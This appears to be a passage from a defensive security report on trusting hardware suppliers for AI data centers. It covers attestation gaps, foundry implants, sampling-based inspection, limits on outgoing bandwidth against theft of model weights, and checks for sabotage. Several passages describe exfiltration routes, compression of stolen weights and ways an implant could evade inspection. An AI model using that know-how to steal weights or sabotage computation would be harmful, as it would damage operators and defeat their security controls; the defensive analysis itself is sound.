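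Attestation measures a chip's code and settings, not its transistors, so the buyer still doesn't know whether the circuits have been tampered with. If someone at the foundry adds a few transistors that corrupt a calculation when a certain pattern appears, the chip keeps its real key and runs its real firmware, so it produces the same report as an unaltered chip. The same is true if someone changes the design before it reaches the foundry. Evidence about the circuits would have to come from something like the measured assurance that the Pentagon has been trying to develop.

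Attestation reduces the need to trust the shipping company, the server assembler and the data center's staff, but not the chip's designer, the foundry or the company that packages the chip.

According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), an accelerator using confidential computing releases the keys for encrypted work only after attestation checks succeed. Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this protection is improving but still has gaps.

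Gu and colleagues found that the H100 system encrypted the contents of commands and data transfers but left some management information exposed. Someone who controlled the server could read that information and alter some of it. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia. They couldn't fully assess one important data path because Nvidia doesn't publish the software involved. They also tested only one accelerator at a time, whereas a large model runs on many.

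*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory or the direct links between accelerators, and that Nvidia added both protections in the next generation, Blackwell. But *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on the B300, a newer Blackwell model, a customer can verify the accelerators but not the software that manages the switches between them, or the routes that software has set for the data.

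Thiergart and colleagues add that Blackwell relies on the server's main processor to help isolate memory and verify code. A buyer therefore has to trust the maker of that processor as well as Nvidia. They cite a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, as evidence that an accelerator could protect itself without the processor's help.

Most of these problems look fixable with better engineering. A factory implant is different, because confidential computing assumes that the chip itself can be trusted. Gu and colleagues' threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside, but someone who adds an implant during manufacturing doesn't need to open the package later.

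*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending attestation to an entire data center. An operator could combine reports from its processors, accelerators and network chips with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can verify. This would make it harder to swap a device unnoticed after installation. Aarne describes the existing tools as a patchwork that still needs research and precise standards.

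### Inspecting a sample

Physical inspection can reveal things that records and attestation miss, such as an extra chip on a circuit board. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes increasingly thorough inspections: looking at a server from the outside, opening it, X-raying its parts and comparing them with a known good example, and taking it apart destructively. These inspections are meant for international agreements, under which inspectors would visit a data center whose owner might be cheating. A developer checking its own purchases has an easier job, because it can take apart as many machines as it can afford.

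Suppose a share p of the accelerators carry an implant and inspection always detects it. A randomly chosen accelerator is clean with probability 1 − p, so n accelerators are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one implant is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. For this chance to be at least 95%, (1 − p)^n must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The table also shows what it would cost to destroy the sample, based on MIRI's assumed price of $4 million per 72-accelerator rack. That is about $55,600 per accelerator, including its share of the rack's other equipment.

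| Accelerators with an implant | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one | Cost of destroying the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $17 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $166 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $1.7 billion |

The operator of a 1-gigawatt site with 514,000 accelerators could reasonably destroy 299 of them to inspect them. The 10-megawatt site from the supply estimates has only about 5,100 accelerators, so even a single implant there would be more common than 1 in 10,000. The operator would have to inspect 4,845 accelerators to have a 95% chance of finding it. Only inspections that leave the hardware usable, such as X-rays, are realistic on that scale.

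Real inspections also miss things. If an inspector recognizes only one implant in ten, the number of samples needed rises from the 299 in the first row to 2,995. *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) describes research at the University of Maryland into malicious circuits that stay dormant until an attacker supplies the right input. The researchers are studying how the rarity and complexity of this trigger affect the chance of detection. Rekhi and colleagues conclude that testing alone has limits, and recommend also looking for the extra power use or loss of performance that a hidden circuit might cause. A very small circuit may have too little effect on either to be noticed.

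MIRI leaves open whether even a destructive teardown favors the inspector or the attacker, but it expects that a capable inspection agency would make an attacker hesitate.

Sampling is least effective when an attacker puts an implant in a single chosen rack. The 1-gigawatt site has about 7,140 racks. Destroying ten to inspect them would cost $40 million and have a 0.14% chance of including the altered one. The operator would have to inspect 6,783 racks for a 95% chance. One rack may be all the attacker needs, because a modern rack has enough memory for more than two copies of even the largest models, according to MIRI. An intelligence service that learns which rack will go into a Weight Enclave, the isolated area for systems that handle the weights, can alter only that rack.

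The operator can make this harder by hiding where each rack will go. Suppose it buys 7,140 identical racks and, after delivery, randomly picks 71 for the enclave. An attacker who altered one rack would have only a 1% chance of reaching the enclave. For a 95% chance, the attacker would have to alter nearly 300 racks, and the operator could then expect to find an altered rack by inspecting about 70. This helps only a large buyer, and only if the enclave uses the same racks as the rest of the site. Replacement parts would also need to be assigned randomly after delivery, since an order for spares could reveal where they were going.

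### Isolation and a limit on outgoing data

An attacker whose implant copies the weights still has to get them out of the data center. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic argument for limiting outgoing data, which is that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The limit works even if the operator doesn't know which supplier an attacker has infiltrated. A strict limit therefore comes closer than any other measure to replacing trust in suppliers, at least for preventing theft.

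Thiergart and colleagues want hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave to enforce the bandwidth limit, so that it holds even if other defenses fail. They do not specify an exact speed. Sending a 1-terabyte model would take 93 days at 1 megabit per second and about 51 years at 5 kilobits per second.

A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights first, as the title of *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) indicates. An operator should therefore base its outgoing-data limit on the size of the smallest useful version of the model. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* reports that text usually compresses much better than weights, so an operator that compresses its legitimate answers can set a stricter limit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends also requiring every outgoing message to match an incoming request, and reports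 that Anthropic already limits outgoing data.

Because of the limit, Thiergart and colleagues would require developers to move larger files between enclaves on encrypted drives, and they concede that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They also assume that the weights are much larger than anything that legitimately leaves the enclave, which might not be true of a site that produces large amounts of video.

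Isolation also has to cover routes other than the network cables. A hidden device could try to send data by radio, through power cables, or as vibrations in the cooling pipes. MIRI estimates that metal enclosures, electrical filters, deliberate noise and sensors could limit these leaks to a few kilobits per second. The equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or at most about 0.5% of the racks' price. The estimate is promising but comes from three weeks of research, and MIRI expects that governments would want to build and attack a prototype before relying on the design.

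Weights could also leave the building in failed hardware. An implant with its own storage could save a copy, which would go out with the broken machine when the operator returns it under warranty. A high-security site should destroy failed parts instead of returning them, which would make its frequent repairs more expensive.

The bandwidth limit does little to protect small secrets, such as the intelligence reports that agencies would process in the AI Action Plan's data centers. At 5 kilobits per second, a 50-kilobyte document would take 80 seconds to send, and an encryption key would take a fraction of a second.

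The operator also has to trust the device that enforces the limit. This is a much smaller problem than trusting half a million accelerators, because a site needs few such devices and they can be simple enough for the formal verification that RAND wants. The operator could put two devices from different suppliers in series, as Thiergart and colleagues require for encryption devices.

### Corrupted results and disabled machines

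An implant could sabotage a model's training even at a perfectly isolated site. Isolation makes it harder for an attacker to send the implant a command, but the implant could start on a set date or react to a pattern in the training data. A site that runs models for users also has to let in their requests, and one of those could trigger the implant.

Confidential computing also does little to prevent sabotage. Gu and colleagues point out that it isn't designed to keep machines running. It also doesn't correct faulty calculations inside the protected part of a chip. In their building rules, Thiergart and colleagues make the choice of government secure-room requirements depend partly on whether the operator is worried only about the theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage.

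The operator can check for corrupted results by repeating some of the work on another supplier's accelerators. The sample sizes are the same as for inspecting accelerators, so if an implant corrupts 1 in 100 answers, the operator needs to repeat 299 answers. This costs far less than destroying accelerators, and the operator of a finished model could do it every day.

An implant that corrupts only a few important answers would probably escape detection, as would an implant in one chosen rack. Accelerators from different makers also round numbers differently, so the operator would have trouble telling a subtle attack from an ordinary rounding difference. Training is even harder to check, because a small error early on can affect everything that follows.

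Disabled machines are at least easy to notice. An operator that buys from two suppliers could keep part of the site running if all of one supplier's accelerators failed on the same day. It would still have less capacity until replacements arrived, which could take months during a shortage.

### Which parts still need a trusted source

The answer depends on what the site protects and on how easily the operator can contain or replace each part.

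| Part | Protection against theft of weights | Protection against sabotage | Trusted source needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices that limit outgoing data | Two in a row from different suppliers | Spares | Yes |
| Accelerators, including memory and packaging | Isolation and a strict limit on outgoing data | Repeating some of the work, which can miss targeted errors | Yes, unless theft of weights is the only concern |
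| Main processors | The same limit | The same checks | Yes, while accelerators depend on them for protection |
| Server management controllers | A separate, isolated network | Firmware checks and spares | Preferably |
| Switches, optical transceivers and drives | Encryption | Spares from another supplier | Usually not |
| Cables, power supplies and cooling parts | Filters and inspection | Spares from another supplier | Usually not |

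Large transformers are an exception among the power equipment. They are expensive and slow to replace, so an operator that can't keep a spare has good reason to be careful about who makes them.

Accelerators affect the cost of a supplier rule more than any other component. A site that only runs a finished model, strictly limits outgoing data and can tolerate an occasional wrong answer could probably use ordinary commercial accelerators. Its operator could then spend the trusted-hardware budget on the devices at the site's edge, which are far cheaper and fewer.

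A site that trains models for the military or automates AI research can't rely on isolation in the same way, because corrupted results could do as much damage as theft. It needs accelerators from a trusted supply chain, including the designer, the foundry, the memory maker and the packaging company. Repeated checks and a second supplier would reduce the risk, but no available test can show that a finished accelerator is free of implants.
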